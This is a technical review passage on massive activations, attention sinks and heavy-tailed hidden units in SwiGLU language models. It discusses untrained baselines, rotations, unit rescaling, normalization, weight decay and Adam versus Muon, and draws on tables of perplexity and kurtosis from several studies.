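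A score of 0.46 is closer to no sink than it looks, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few tokens have few alternatives. If every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly, the first token would still score 0.29. Every hidden unit in the layer reads channel 894, so a strongly negative value changes many units besides unit 1417. The result shows that the first token's sink depends on what this feed-forward layer writes, but not that a sink always needs a spike. Models can be trained to have sinks without large spikes.

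### Late layers remove the spike

If a spike remained until the end of the network, the normalization before the final prediction would make all spike tokens look alike, and the model could hardly use a first token to predict the second. But the token's other content is still in the residual stream, because normalization only shrinks the copy each layer reads, so subtracting the spike makes that content readable again.

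Sun, Canziani and colleagues list the late layers that do this in each model:

| Model | Feed-forward layers in the model | Layers that cancel the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | feed-forward 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | feed-forward 39, attention 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | feed-forward 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | feed-forward 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | feed-forward 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
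| Qwen3 8B | 36 | feed-forward 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | attention 40 |

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward layer that cancels the spike has the same quadratic structure as the one that creates it, with unusually large matrices for the spike channels. This would explain why Yang and colleagues saw a second group of spikes in the hidden vectors of late layers. The trigger may be simple, since the layer's input is almost constant for spike tokens and a unit's gate weights can match it. But cancellation doesn't require hidden units. Attention layers take part in it in four of the seven models, and in Qwen3 14B an attention layer does it alone.

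### Is the outlier unit from FP8 training a rare detector?

The outlier unit that Fishman and colleagues tracked through long training had a gate input with an absolute value above 1 on about 99% of the tokens in a batch, whereas a spike unit reaches extreme values on only a few. The units' outputs may differ less, because if the outlier unit's gate input is strongly negative, the gate is closed and the unit outputs almost nothing.

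A fully aligned unit has a value of about 64 when its gate input is 8 and about 0.02 when it is −8. The unit is therefore large on nearly every token if its gate is mostly open. If the gate is mostly closed, the unit behaves like a spike unit, staying near zero except on the rare inputs that open the gate.

The histogram in the paper's appendix plots absolute values, so it can't settle this, but it gives some indication that the inputs mostly share one sign. A bell curve centred on 8 with a standard deviation of 3 puts about 0.8% of the inputs within 1 of zero and about 4% within 2.7, close to the measured 1% and 3.5%. One centred on −8 fits equally well. A curve centred on zero would need a standard deviation of 60 to 80 to leave so few inputs near zero, which would require very long gate weight vectors or inputs that consistently point along them.

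The timing of the outliers suggests that the gate is mostly closed. Fishman and colleagues describe the late outliers as sporadic, whereas a unit with a value of about 64 on every token would raise the maximum steadily, and the FP8 scale could adapt. However, a gate that is usually open could still produce occasional jumps, and Fishman and colleagues don't identify the tokens on which the extremes occurred. Plotting the unit's signed gate inputs would show whether the gate is mostly closed.

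The residual stream contains both kinds of outlier, but in different channels. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for residual channels that are large on many tokens and found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these channels had massive activations.

### No extreme unit is known to encode content

None of these studies identifies an extreme hidden unit that responds to a topic, a concept or the frequency of a word. The vocabulary test is evidence against such responses, as is Mao and colleagues' finding that the first tokens of random five-token sequences spiked without any meaningful context.

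The trigger closest to content is a group of words with little meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the token "2" has massive activations only in certain contexts, such as dates and years. In Mixtral, words such as "and" and "of" have them mostly early in long inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models can store a spike on such tokens with little loss of information. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also cite earlier work that linked outliers in BERT-sized models to token frequency, but those outliers were residual channels.

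Yona and colleagues selected units by their response to the beginning-of-sequence token, as did Oh and colleagues. Mao and colleagues selected them by their response to a first token. These searches were not designed to find content units and would miss one that spikes on a rare concept. Some of the large values outside the outlier tokens and channels in the table by Zhang and colleagues could come from such units, but nobody has traced them.

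### A constant or a marker?

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations act as biases, fixed numbers that a model adds whatever the input. In 100 sequences, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the largest in Llama 2 13B averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. They then replaced the massive activations in the layer where these first appear, either with zero or with their average over other text:

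| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B, WikiText perplexity | Llama 2 7B, average accuracy | Llama 2 13B, WikiText perplexity | Llama 2 13B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The exact size of a spike therefore carries no information that these tests can detect, but the model needs a large value there.

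The test gives less evidence about the role of the spikes' location, because it replaced their values without changing which tokens had them. An ordinary bias is the same for every token, but these spikes occur on only a few. They could therefore also mark "start of text or delimiter" by where they occur, even if their size is fixed.

A spike on the first token gives later tokens no information about the text, since every text has a first token. Spikes on delimiters could be more informative, because delimiters vary in position and could mark sentence boundaries. But Llama 2 13B spikes only on the first token, so models don't generally need this marker.

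Yona and colleagues' fix for repeated words also tests whether spikes after the first token matter. On every token after the first, it replaces the value input of unit 7890 in Llama 2 7B with that unit's value input from the second token. This blocks later spikes in the unit, and it changed accuracy on five tests by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points. These small changes suggest that later spikes matter little for accuracy, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Unit 10411, the model's other main spike unit, could still respond to delimiters, and a similar fix lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each test.

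The two readings are compatible if one describes what activates the unit and the other what its output does. The unit detects a token that is isolated in early attention and writes its output there, and the rest of the network uses that output mostly as a constant.

Training also seems to affect how much the model depends on the constant. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues blanked parts of the first token's input to every attention layer after the spike, choosing the channels with the largest RMSNorm gains rather than the largest activations. Blanking 10% to 70% of the channels left average accuracy on five tests slightly above the original 64.4%, but blanking all of them reduced it to 37.9%. When they fine-tuned the model with the entire input blanked, average accuracy recovered to 62.2%. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems recovered less well, reaching 14.6% compared with 20.3% after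 ordinary fine-tuning.

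## Would an untrained or a rotated gated layer show the same extremes?

A few hidden units spike on first tokens, and some models fail without them, but neither fact shows how much of the spike comes from training. Multiplying two numbers can produce heavy tails even without training, and a change of coordinates can create or remove an extreme value without changing what the layer computes. A claim that training privileges individual units therefore needs a baseline for both effects.

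### An untrained unit already has heavy tails

Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails.

Take a unit whose gate input z and value v are both Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Replace Swish with an on-off gate that passes z if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. The unit's activation s is then zv when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the gate weights and value weights are orthogonal, z and v are independent:

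1. The mean of s is 0, because v is positive and negative equally often.
2. The gate is open half the time, so z² contributes 1/2 instead of its usual average of 1. The variance of s is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.
3. The fourth power of a Gaussian averages 3, and half of that is 3/2. The fourth moment of s is 3/2 × 3 = 9/2.
4. The kurtosis is (9/2) / (1/2)² = 18, and the excess kurtosis is 15.

If the two weight vectors are identical, s = z² when z is positive. The averages of s, s², s³ and s⁴ are then half the Gaussian averages of z², z⁴, z⁶ and z⁸, which gives 1/2, 3/2, 15/2 and 105/2. The variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, and the fourth moment around the mean is

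105/2 − 4 · (1/2) · (15/2) + 6 · (1/4) · (3/2) − 3 · (1/16) ≈ 39.6

Dividing by (5/4)² gives a kurtosis of 25.3, so the excess kurtosis is about 22. Across all angles, the excess kurtosis peaks at about 23.4, at a cosine of about 0.75. An ungated ReLU unit with a Gaussian input has an excess kurtosis of only 2.4. Most of the heavy tail therefore comes from the gated product, and alignment adds little.

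The smooth Swish gate changes these figures somewhat. If the gate and value are independent, numerical integration gives an excess kurtosis of about 19 when the gate input has a standard deviation of 1. The excess kurtosis approaches 15 as that standard deviation grows and 6 as it shrinks toward zero, because Swish(z) is close to z/2 for small z.

In a layer with Gaussian initial weights, the Gaussian assumption holds exactly across the hidden units of a single token, because each unit's weights are drawn independently. For it to hold for a single unit across many tokens, the inputs must also point in unrelated directions, and in real untrained networks they don't. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and found that the token representations contracted towards a common direction set by the random seed. When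 a unit's inputs share a large common component, its activation changes little from token to token, which lowers its kurtosis. Some units will also be large on every token before training starts.

The activations of a trained unit can have a distribution shaped like the baseline's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the activations of one unit in Gemma 3 4B, which peak sharply at zero and have heavy tails on both sides. Most of its activations had a positive gate input, and the value was positive as often as negative, as it would be if the gate and value were independent.

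### Chance inputs cannot explain the measured tails

Liu (2026), in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, trained a SwiGLU model with 300 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. For the input to each weight matrix, Liu computed the excess kurtosis of every column over 1.5 million held-out tokens, took the highest in each layer, and averaged these maxima over the 20 layers. The average was 1,921 for the input to the down-projection and 35.9 for the input to the attention layer.

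The fair comparison is with the most extreme of the layer's 2,752 hidden units at initialization, not an average unit. With independent Gaussian inputs, 1.5 million tokens are enough to estimate one unit's kurtosis to within about 0.5, so taking the maximum across units raises the baseline by only a few points. Real text repeats common tokens, which makes the estimate noisier, and Liu did not report results for an untrained copy of the model. Still, a kurtosis of 1,921 is about 80 times the highest value the formula gives at any angle.

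Inputs that align with a unit's weights can close this gap. Suppose a unit in a model with 1,024 residual channels has identical gate and value weights of length 1. On one token in 2,000, the normalized input has a cosine of 0.31 with those weights, which makes the gate input 10 and the activation 100. This raises the unit's excess kurtosis from 22 to about 1,270. A random input would almost never produce a gate input of 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean.

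A unit that takes one large value on a fraction p of tokens and stays near 0 elsewhere has a kurtosis of about 1/p, so a kurtosis of 1,921 suggests large activations on about one token in 1,900. Large activations on first tokens alone would give a similar kurtosis if Liu evaluated the model on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length used in training. However, the low kurtosis of the attention inputs is evidence against massive activations on first tokens, because a residual channel that spiked only there would also have a kurtosis of about 2,000.

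Liu also trained a version of the model that controls outliers in the residual stream by reserving 64 channels as "registers", normalizing them separately and penalizing register entries larger than 3. This cut the kurtosis of the attention inputs from 35.9 to 2.85, close to a Gaussian's, but the kurtosis of the down-projection's input was still 1,860. Perplexity before quantization was unchanged at about 23.7. The heavy tails in this model's hidden units therefore do not depend on outlying residual channels, as expected if the units respond to directions rather than single channels.

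Liu explains the persistence with an identity for the product of two factors a and b:

E[(ab)⁴] = E[a⁴] E[b⁴] + Cov(a⁴, b⁴)

Limiting the size of each factor does not remove the covariance, which is large when both factors are extreme on the same tokens. If the factors were independent with mean 0, each would need a kurtosis of about 44 to give the product a kurtosis near 1,900. Liu did not measure the two factors separately, so we can't tell from the data whether the product's high kurtosis comes from heavy-tailed factors or from factors that are extreme on the same tokens. All of these results come from one random seed and one small model.

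### Rotating the hidden vector after the product

Rotating the hidden vector tests whether an extreme belongs to a particular axis. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate it with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign, so each output mixes all the inputs equally. The 2 × 2 version sends (p, q) to ((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2), and larger ones repeat this pattern. The rotation doesn't change the vector's length.

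Suppose a hidden vector has 8,192 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest of size about 1 with random signs. A Hadamard rotation divides the large entry by √8,192 ≈ 90.5 and adds the result, with a plus or minus sign, to every output. The other entries together add a random amount of size about 1 to each output. Every entry of the rotated vector is therefore about +11 or −11, and none stands out. The vector's length stays at about 1,004.

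The rotation removes the spike in a single entry, but the unusual token's hidden vector is still about 11 times as long as one whose entries all have size 1. Evidence about a unit therefore has to come from the concentration in one entry, since an extreme norm is evidence only about the token.

A rotation can also fail to help with rounding. With one scale for the whole token and 4-bit numbers, the step is the largest entry divided by 7:

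| Hidden vector | Largest entry | Step | Length of the rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 1,000 | 143 | 90 |
| After a Hadamard rotation | about 15 | 2.1 | 55 |
| After a random rotation | about 44 | 6.3 | 165 |

Without rotation, all the ordinary entries round to zero, giving an error of about 90. A random rotation spreads the spike unevenly, so some entries are four times as large as others. This makes the rounding step coarser and nearly doubles the total error.

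In *DFRot*, Xiang and Zhang (2024) measured this effect in the normalized residual stream of Llama models. Random rotations greatly increased the rounding error of tokens with massive activations, while Hadamard rotations reduced it only slightly. Both rotations helped ordinary tokens about equally. In Llama 2 7B, 4-bit perplexity was 7.96 with random rotations and 6.27 with Hadamard ones. When Xiang and Zhang kept the tokens with massive activations, often fewer than one in a thousand, in 16 bits, perplexity was 6.17 with both rotations.

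Liu ran similar rotations on the 300-million-parameter model. In the table, "4-bit" means that both the weights and the activations use 4 bits, unless stated otherwise:

| Setting | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unquantized | 23.6 |
| 4-bit weights, unquantized activations | 24.3 |
| 4-bit | 1,727 |
| 4-bit, except the down-projection | 719 |
| 4-bit, except the matrices that read the residual stream | 31.3 |
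| 4-bit, with each linear layer's input rotated separately | 25.5 |
| 4-bit, with the full QuaRot scheme | 26.0 |

The most extreme inputs did not cause most of the damage. Sparing the down-projection left perplexity at 719, while sparing the matrices that read the residual stream lowered it to 31.3, even though the down-projection's inputs had much higher kurtosis.

Liu attributes the gap that remains after rotation mainly to the gated product, and cites the full scheme's 26.0 as support because that scheme adds a rotation before the down-projection. This evidence is weaker than Liu suggests because the description of the separate-rotation variant is unclear. Liu says its rotations cover every linear layer's input, which would include the down-projection's, but also that it lacks the online rotation there. The variant scores 25.5, better than the 31.3 from rounding only the output projections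 of the attention and feed-forward layers without rotation, so the separate rotations must have helped at least one of those projections. Weight rounding alone also accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.9 points that remain. The data are compatible with a residual error from tokens that keep their large norm after rotation.

An untrained gated layer also loses its heavy tails when its hidden vector is rotated, so this loss does not show that training shaped the vector. In an untrained layer, a Hadamard rotation mixes thousands of independent products into nearly Gaussian entries, and the excess kurtosis across units falls from about 15 to about 0. A more informative control would mix the units before the multiplication, by applying the same random rotation to the rows of the gate projection and the up-projection. Each new unit would then receive the same inputs through a random mixture of trained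 weights. If the trained units had much heavier tails than these mixtures, training would have given the individual units structure. None of the studies discussed so far ran this control.

### A unit's size is partly a choice of units

Rotating the hidden vector mixes units, but one can also rescale a single unit without changing the layer's output by multiplying its value weights u by a nonzero number c and dividing its output weights d by c.

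Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this rescaling, among other transformations, to align two models before averaging their weights. With c = 0.001, a unit that is 1,000 on every token becomes 1 on every token, so its size is arbitrary. But a unit that is 1 on most tokens and 1,000 on a few keeps that ratio for every c, so its spikes are a property of the function.

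c can also be negative. Setting c = −1 flips the signs of the value and output weights, which turns an aligned unit into an anti-aligned one without changing the layer's function. The difference between the aligned and anti-aligned units that Fishman and colleagues plotted is therefore a matter of convention, but the absolute cosine between gate and value weights is the same for every c.

The gate weights lack this freedom because, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes, Swish(cz) does not generally equal c · Swish(z). But the two are close when the gate is saturated. Doubling a gate input of 5 raises Swish from 4.97 to 10.00, almost exactly double, while doubling an input of 1 raises it 2.4-fold. In a spike unit, scale can therefore move almost freely among all three weight vectors.

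An L2 penalty removes most of this freedom, because it is lowest when the value and output weights have the same length. If ‖u‖ = 10 and ‖d‖ = 0.1, the sum of squares is 100.01. Setting c = 0.1 gives both vectors length 1 and lowers the sum to 2 without changing the function. *PathProx* (2022) proves a general version of this, the neural balance theorem, for units whose output scales in proportion to their input weights. A SwiGLU unit's output scales this way with its value weights when the gate is held fixed, but not with all its input weights together.

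The balance can extend to all three vectors. With a saturated gate, the equations behind the alignment theorem already make the gate and value weights equally long. For the value and output weights, let δₙ again be the derivative of the loss on sample n with respect to the unit's activation sₙ. Taking the dot product of each of these two vectors with its own loss gradient gives

u · ∇ᵤL = d · ∇_dL = Σ δₙsₙ

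At a stationary point with penalty strength μ, each gradient equals −μ times its weight vector, so u and d are equally long too.

Under plain gradient descent with small steps, weight decay and the loss gradient together can bring a pair closer to balance. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, objects that weight decay does not restore balance because it shrinks both members of a pair by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged, but this is true only of the decay step alone. The loss gradient then adds the same amount to ‖u‖² and ‖d‖², because the two dot products above are equal. Suppose the squared lengths are 100 and 1. Decay halves them to 50 and 0.5, and the loss gradient restores their product to 100 by adding about 1.44 to each. They become about 51.4 and 1.94, so their ratio falls from 100 to about 26.

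This argument fails for AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. Kim trained a SwiGLU model with 1.2 billion parameters for 10,000 steps using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. In the unmodified run, the norms of the up-projection and down-projection ended within 4% of each other in every layer. In a second run, Kim rescaled matched pairs of matrices before training, more strongly in deeper layers, without changing the function the model computes. The ratio of the two norms started at about 4,400 in the last layer, and after training it was still about 63 in the most unbalanced layer. The final perplexity was 221, compared with 24 for the unmodified run, so AdamW's path depends on scales that don't affect the function.

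Models that start balanced may therefore stay close to balance, but weight decay does not guarantee it in practice. Kim's ratios also describe whole matrices, which can match even when individual units differ widely.

### Which measurements pass these checks?

The table applies the baseline and the scale check to measurements from this literature. The untrained levels come from the Gaussian model above. For token ratios and trigger shares, the calculation uses the tail of a product of two Gaussians. The largest value drawn from such a product grows only slowly with the number of draws.

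| Measurement | Untrained level | Trained models | Does rescaling a unit change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest excess kurtosis of a hidden unit (Liu) | about 20 to 30 | 1,921 | no |
| Largest token divided by the median token (Yang and colleagues) | about 2 | above 49 for three matrix inputs in Mistral 7B | yes |
| Largest absolute activation (Zhang and colleagues) | depends on weight scale | 376 to 6,559 | yes |
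| "Column-wise" label (Kim and colleagues) | "none" | most matrix inputs | yes |
| One unit's share of the trigger channel's squared coefficients (Mao and colleagues) | about 5% | 99.98% | no |
| Absolute gate–value cosine (Gerstner and Schütze) | about 0.01 | mostly near 0, with outliers in most layers | no |

Liu's kurtosis, Mao and colleagues' share and the gate–value cosine pass both checks. Kurtosis divides by the squared variance, which cancels a unit's scale, and Mao and colleagues' coefficient already corrects for scale. Mao and colleagues' untrained level is the concentration expected in the most concentrated of 2,048 random channels.

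The token ratio far exceeds its baseline, but different hidden units can have the largest value on the spike token and on the median token, so multiplying only the spiking unit's value weights would change the ratio. Still, many units would have to differ in scale by large factors to explain ratios above 49, and a unit that is large on every token would lower the ratio.

The "column-wise" label has a more direct problem. It compares the variances of columns, and making a unit's value weights ten times as long multiplies its variance by a hundred. For a hidden vector, the label may therefore reflect arbitrary scales as much as rare spikes. For matrices with column-wise outliers, Kim and colleagues recommend a rotation that mixes columns within each token, and in their tests a rotation that mixed tokens left those outliers largely intact. This helps in choosing a rotation, but a unit's scale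 alone could produce the same pattern.

Fishman and colleagues' weight plots are partial evidence on this question. The rising correlation between a unit's gate and value weights does not depend on scale, and the unit's early state serves as an untrained baseline. Smaller output weights could offset growth in the value weights alone, but they could not offset growth in the gate weights while the gate is far from saturation.

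Removing a unit deletes the product sd, so the effect is the same at every scale. This problem therefore does not affect the experiments that collapsed Llama models by removing one weight or five units, but those experiments did not use rotated units as a control. Oh and colleagues' reverse test, in which a model kept only its top few units in one layer, comes closest to such a control because it compares specific units with all the others. Deleting random directions of the hidden vector and measuring the damage would show whether the concentration in single units is unusual.

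## Do the extremes come from the gate, the normalization or the optimizer?

To separate the effects of the gate, the normalization and the optimizer, researchers have to retrain a model with one of them changed, because nearly all finished models combine the three in the same way. Sun and colleagues, who derived the quadratic formula for spike channels, published a broad set of such runs.

### Retraining with one setting changed

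Their baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, 4,096 residual channels and 11,008 hidden units per layer, trained with AdamW on the DCLM text collection. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion. They changed one setting at a time, retrained the model, and recorded its perplexity and largest activation on text from C4.

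These activations are values in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues did not report hidden values or gate–value cosines for the retrained models, so the runs test the alignment account only indirectly.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Largest residual activation |
|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, RMSNorm before each layer) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| GELU layer without a gate | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 |
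| Attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 10.8 | 637 |
| Second RMSNorm after each layer | 9.8 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| Elementwise tanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |

Each setting has only one result, and varying the learning rate from a quarter of the baseline to four times it gave largest activations between 1,447 and 3,818. The 12% gap between SwiGLU and GELU therefore means little.

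### Spikes without a gate

A GELU unit has one vector of input weights, so it has no separate gate and value weights to align. The GELU model still produced a massive activation about as large as the SwiGLU model's, at the same perplexity, so massive activations do not require alignment or a product of gate and value. The linear and attention-only models have no feed-forward hidden units, yet their massive activations exceeded 600. Sun and colleagues explain that these models build up large values gradually over many layers, while GELU and SwiGLU layers produce most of the growth in one step.

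A gate lets a unit produce a spike with smaller weights. Suppose a spike token's normalized input has 4,096 channels and a cosine of 0.9 with a unit's input weights. Its projection onto a weight vector of length 1 is then 57.6. To add 3,400 to a residual channel, a GELU unit needs an input weight vector and an output weight whose sizes multiply to about 59, or 7.7 each if they are equal. A SwiGLU unit with aligned gate and value weights squares the projection, so its gate weights, value weights and output weight need a size of only about 1 each. The sum of squares that weight decay acts on is about 118 for the GELU unit and 3 for the SwiGLU unit.

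The hidden values also differ, reaching about 440 in this example's GELU unit and about 3,400 in its SwiGLU unit, although both units write the same amount to the residual stream. Equally large residual spikes can thus come from hidden values of very different sizes. This fits the measurements by Yang and colleagues, who found large residual values in both gated and ungated models but extreme inputs to the down-projection only in the gated ones.

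### A second normalization shrinks the spike

RMSNorm scales a vector with 4,096 entries to length 64 before applying the gains. If a second RMSNorm follows each layer, the layer can add at most 64 times a channel's gain to that residual channel. Reaching 520 in a channel requires a gain above 8 or several layers that write to it.

The second normalization also reduces the effect of making a large hidden value larger. If one unit contributes a vector of length 100 to the layer's output and all other units together contribute length 1, the normalized output already points almost exactly along that unit's output weights. Raising the unit's contribution to 10,000 would change the result very little, so the gradient pushing the value higher is almost zero. In the gradient account of alignment, that gradient is what aligns and lengthens the gate and value weights. Smaller hidden spikes would therefore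 be expected in such models, and Oh and colleagues found them in Gemma 2, which has this extra normalization. However, the normalization comes after the down-projection, so it does not cap the hidden values themselves.

In the variant that reached only 92, input normalization applies to queries and keys alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that spikes arise mainly to influence queries and keys. Their description also suggests that spikes may stay small in this variant because large ones would be dangerous, since the feed-forward layers would receive the residual stream at full size and SwiGLU units would roughly square any spike in it.

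The tanh variant bounds each channel separately, so a large channel no longer shrinks all the others. The largest activation fell to 153, which supports the view that spikes depend on RMSNorm dividing by the length of the whole vector. All three variants kept SwiGLU and weight decay, the main ingredients of Fishman and colleagues' theorem, so those ingredients are not enough to produce activations in the thousands.

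### Weight decay limits the spike

In the theorem, alignment follows from weight decay, and Dong and colleagues attribute outliers in feed-forward layers to that alignment. But without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, to 12,275, so weight decay is not necessary for large spikes, and in this model it limited them.

The normalization before the next layer may explain this. Suppose all other channels together have length 64. A spike of 3,818 then makes up 99.99% of the vector's length, and a spike of 12,275 makes up 99.999%. The next layer receives almost the same input in both cases, so further growth hardly changes the loss. Weight decay limits that growth by shrinking the weights that produce the spike. The increase without weight decay also doesn't require the weights to change much. If the gate, value and output weights of an aligned unit each became 48% longer, the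 unit's contribution would grow by a factor of 3.2.

This run doesn't show whether the weights aligned. A loss that pushes a unit's value upwards can align its gate and value weights without weight decay, so the larger spike is compatible with alignment. The spike is evidence against the stronger claim that weight decay causes the extremes.

Longer training also does not consistently produce larger extremes. The largest residual activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848 when Sun and colleagues doubled the number of tokens, whereas Fishman and colleagues saw hidden extremes appear after 200 billion tokens. A residual spike can shrink while a hidden value grows, if the output weights shrink faster than the hidden value grows. The timing is harder to reconcile, because Sun and colleagues' model had spikes after at most 100 billion tokens, but the unit that Fishman and colleagues tracked aligned between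 125 and 210 billion. Spike units may align earlier than that unit did, or large spikes may not need strong alignment.

### Attention changes the spike without touching the gate

Changing only the attention layers affected the largest activation more than replacing SwiGLU with GELU did. Shrinking each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced it to 291. Adding a gate that depended on the token's current representation to the attention output reduced it more, to 186 with one gate per head and 202 with one per channel, with almost no change in perplexity. Gates that did not depend on the token left the largest activation between about 1,800 and 1,900. Sun and colleagues infer that attention sinks act as a substitute for an explicit gate.

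The largest values came from changing which tokens counted towards the training loss. When Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose to 38,470 at the baseline's perplexity, while the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46% to 13%. Extending the range to position 5,120 gave 42,365. They do not explain this growth. It may have occurred because the loss no longer included the prediction of the second token, so a spike on the first token could harm that prediction without raising the loss.

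Every model in these attention and position experiments used SwiGLU with the same weight decay, yet the largest activation ranged from 186 to 42,365. The theorem's premises are the same for all of these models, so it can't predict how large a spike becomes, which depends heavily on how the rest of the network uses the spike.

### How the gains and the feed-forward weights combine

RMSNorm's learned gains also affect the input to a hidden unit. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, they make the first token's input unusually long. Shi and colleagues measured how unevenly a vector's squared length is spread over its entries in that layer. Their measure is 1 if one entry accounts for all of the squared length and 1/d if it is spread equally over d entries.

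The first token's vectors were more concentrated than those of other tokens after each of the three feed-forward matrices, and the gap was largest in layer 7. Because the gate and up-projections output one entry per hidden unit, a relatively small group of units received much of the first token's gate input and value before the two were multiplied.

Shi and colleagues then removed each part of layer 7 in turn:

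- Without the feed-forward layer, the first token still became large in the middle layers, but the large values faded in deeper ones.
- Without the normalization before it, the massive activation survived at a much smaller size.

They conclude that the feed-forward layer generates the spike and the normalization regulates its size. The second result is hard to interpret, because removing RMSNorm removes both the gains and the rescaling to a standard length. The spike grows with the square of the input's length, so an unnormalized input a third as long as the normalized one would make the spike nine times smaller even if every gain were 1.

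The gains can also increase the alignment between a unit's gate and value weights, because folding a gain into G and U multiplies the same channel's entry in both. If the two vectors agree only in that channel and have a cosine of 0.5, a gain of 3 on the channel and 1 elsewhere raises the cosine to 0.9. A cosine computed from the stored weights alone can therefore differ from the one that determines the spike.

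The evidence for a single decisive layer is weaker outside Qwen3. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the length of the first token's normalized input keeps rising after the layer where the spike arises, instead of peaking there. Dong and colleagues also found gains below 1 in models with linear attention and typically above 1 in models with softmax attention. Their Qwen model had larger gains and more aligned gate and value weights than their linear-attention model, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the alignment to the gains.

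### Adam favours the axes in which the weights are stored

Adam and AdamW divide each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore takes steps about as large as one with consistently large gradients.

This makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have a steady gradient of (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves them along (3, 1), while Adam moves them along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in those axes, but that step is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Gradient descent gives the same step in either set of axes.

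Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam by ruling out other explanations for outliers in the residual stream. If the axes were arbitrary, a token's channel values should have a kurtosis of about 3, as a Gaussian does. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and rotating the vectors lowered it to almost exactly 3. Replacing the normalization's learned per-channel gains with a single gain for the whole vector left the tails at least as heavy.

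Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the first, all layers used the same rotation. The residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but once rotated back for the layers to use, its vectors had tails about as heavy as the original model's. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, and the vectors entering the feed-forward layers had only small tails. The loss was essentially the same in both models. The outliers thus grow mainly when all layers share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues did not test their suspicion about the optimizer by training a model with a different one.

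Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories with two different optimizers. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive. It is strong evidence for their small model, but larger models can have other sources of outliers.

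### Muon removes the outliers only with other changes

Muon is an optimizer that rescales a whole gradient matrix at once. For a gradient UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the strength of each direction, its update is approximately UVᵀ. This gives all directions equal strength. Rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way, so Muon does not favour the axes in which the matrix is stored.

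*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam and Muon in 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style models trained on 100 billion tokens. Its default Muon recipe keeps Adam for the embeddings, because using Muon there slows training. It also tested a learned matrix that mixes the embedding's channels and a normalization with one gain for the whole vector. The last two columns give perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations.

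| Training recipe | Excess kurtosis | 4-bit perplexity | 4-bit perplexity with hidden vectors rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 934 | 15.7 |
| Muon for all weights | 361 | about 1,000,000 | 24.5 |
| Muon, single gain | 66.7 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| Muon, embedding mixing | 703 | 99.7 | 22.1 |
| Muon, single gain and embedding mixing | 0.04 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

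Before quantization, all six models had a perplexity between 11.2 and 12.3.

Changing only the optimizer barely reduced the kurtosis when Adam still trained the embeddings, and even with Muon throughout, the kurtosis remained at 361. Elhage and colleagues kept Adam and removed the per-channel gains, and outliers also remained. These results would both be explained if Adam and the gains can each favour individual channels, since removing one leaves the other. Outliers in the embeddings could also contribute, because the residual stream carries them to every layer.

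The full recipe also prevented massive activations in the residual stream over a trillion tokens of training, though attention sinks remained. The resulting model averaged 44.4 on ten benchmarks before quantization, slightly below the 45.9 of an Adam model.

### Why hidden units are a different case

We should expect the residual stream's axes to be arbitrary, but elementwise multiplication privileges the axes of a SwiGLU hidden layer regardless of the optimizer. Even an untrained layer has an excess kurtosis of about 15.

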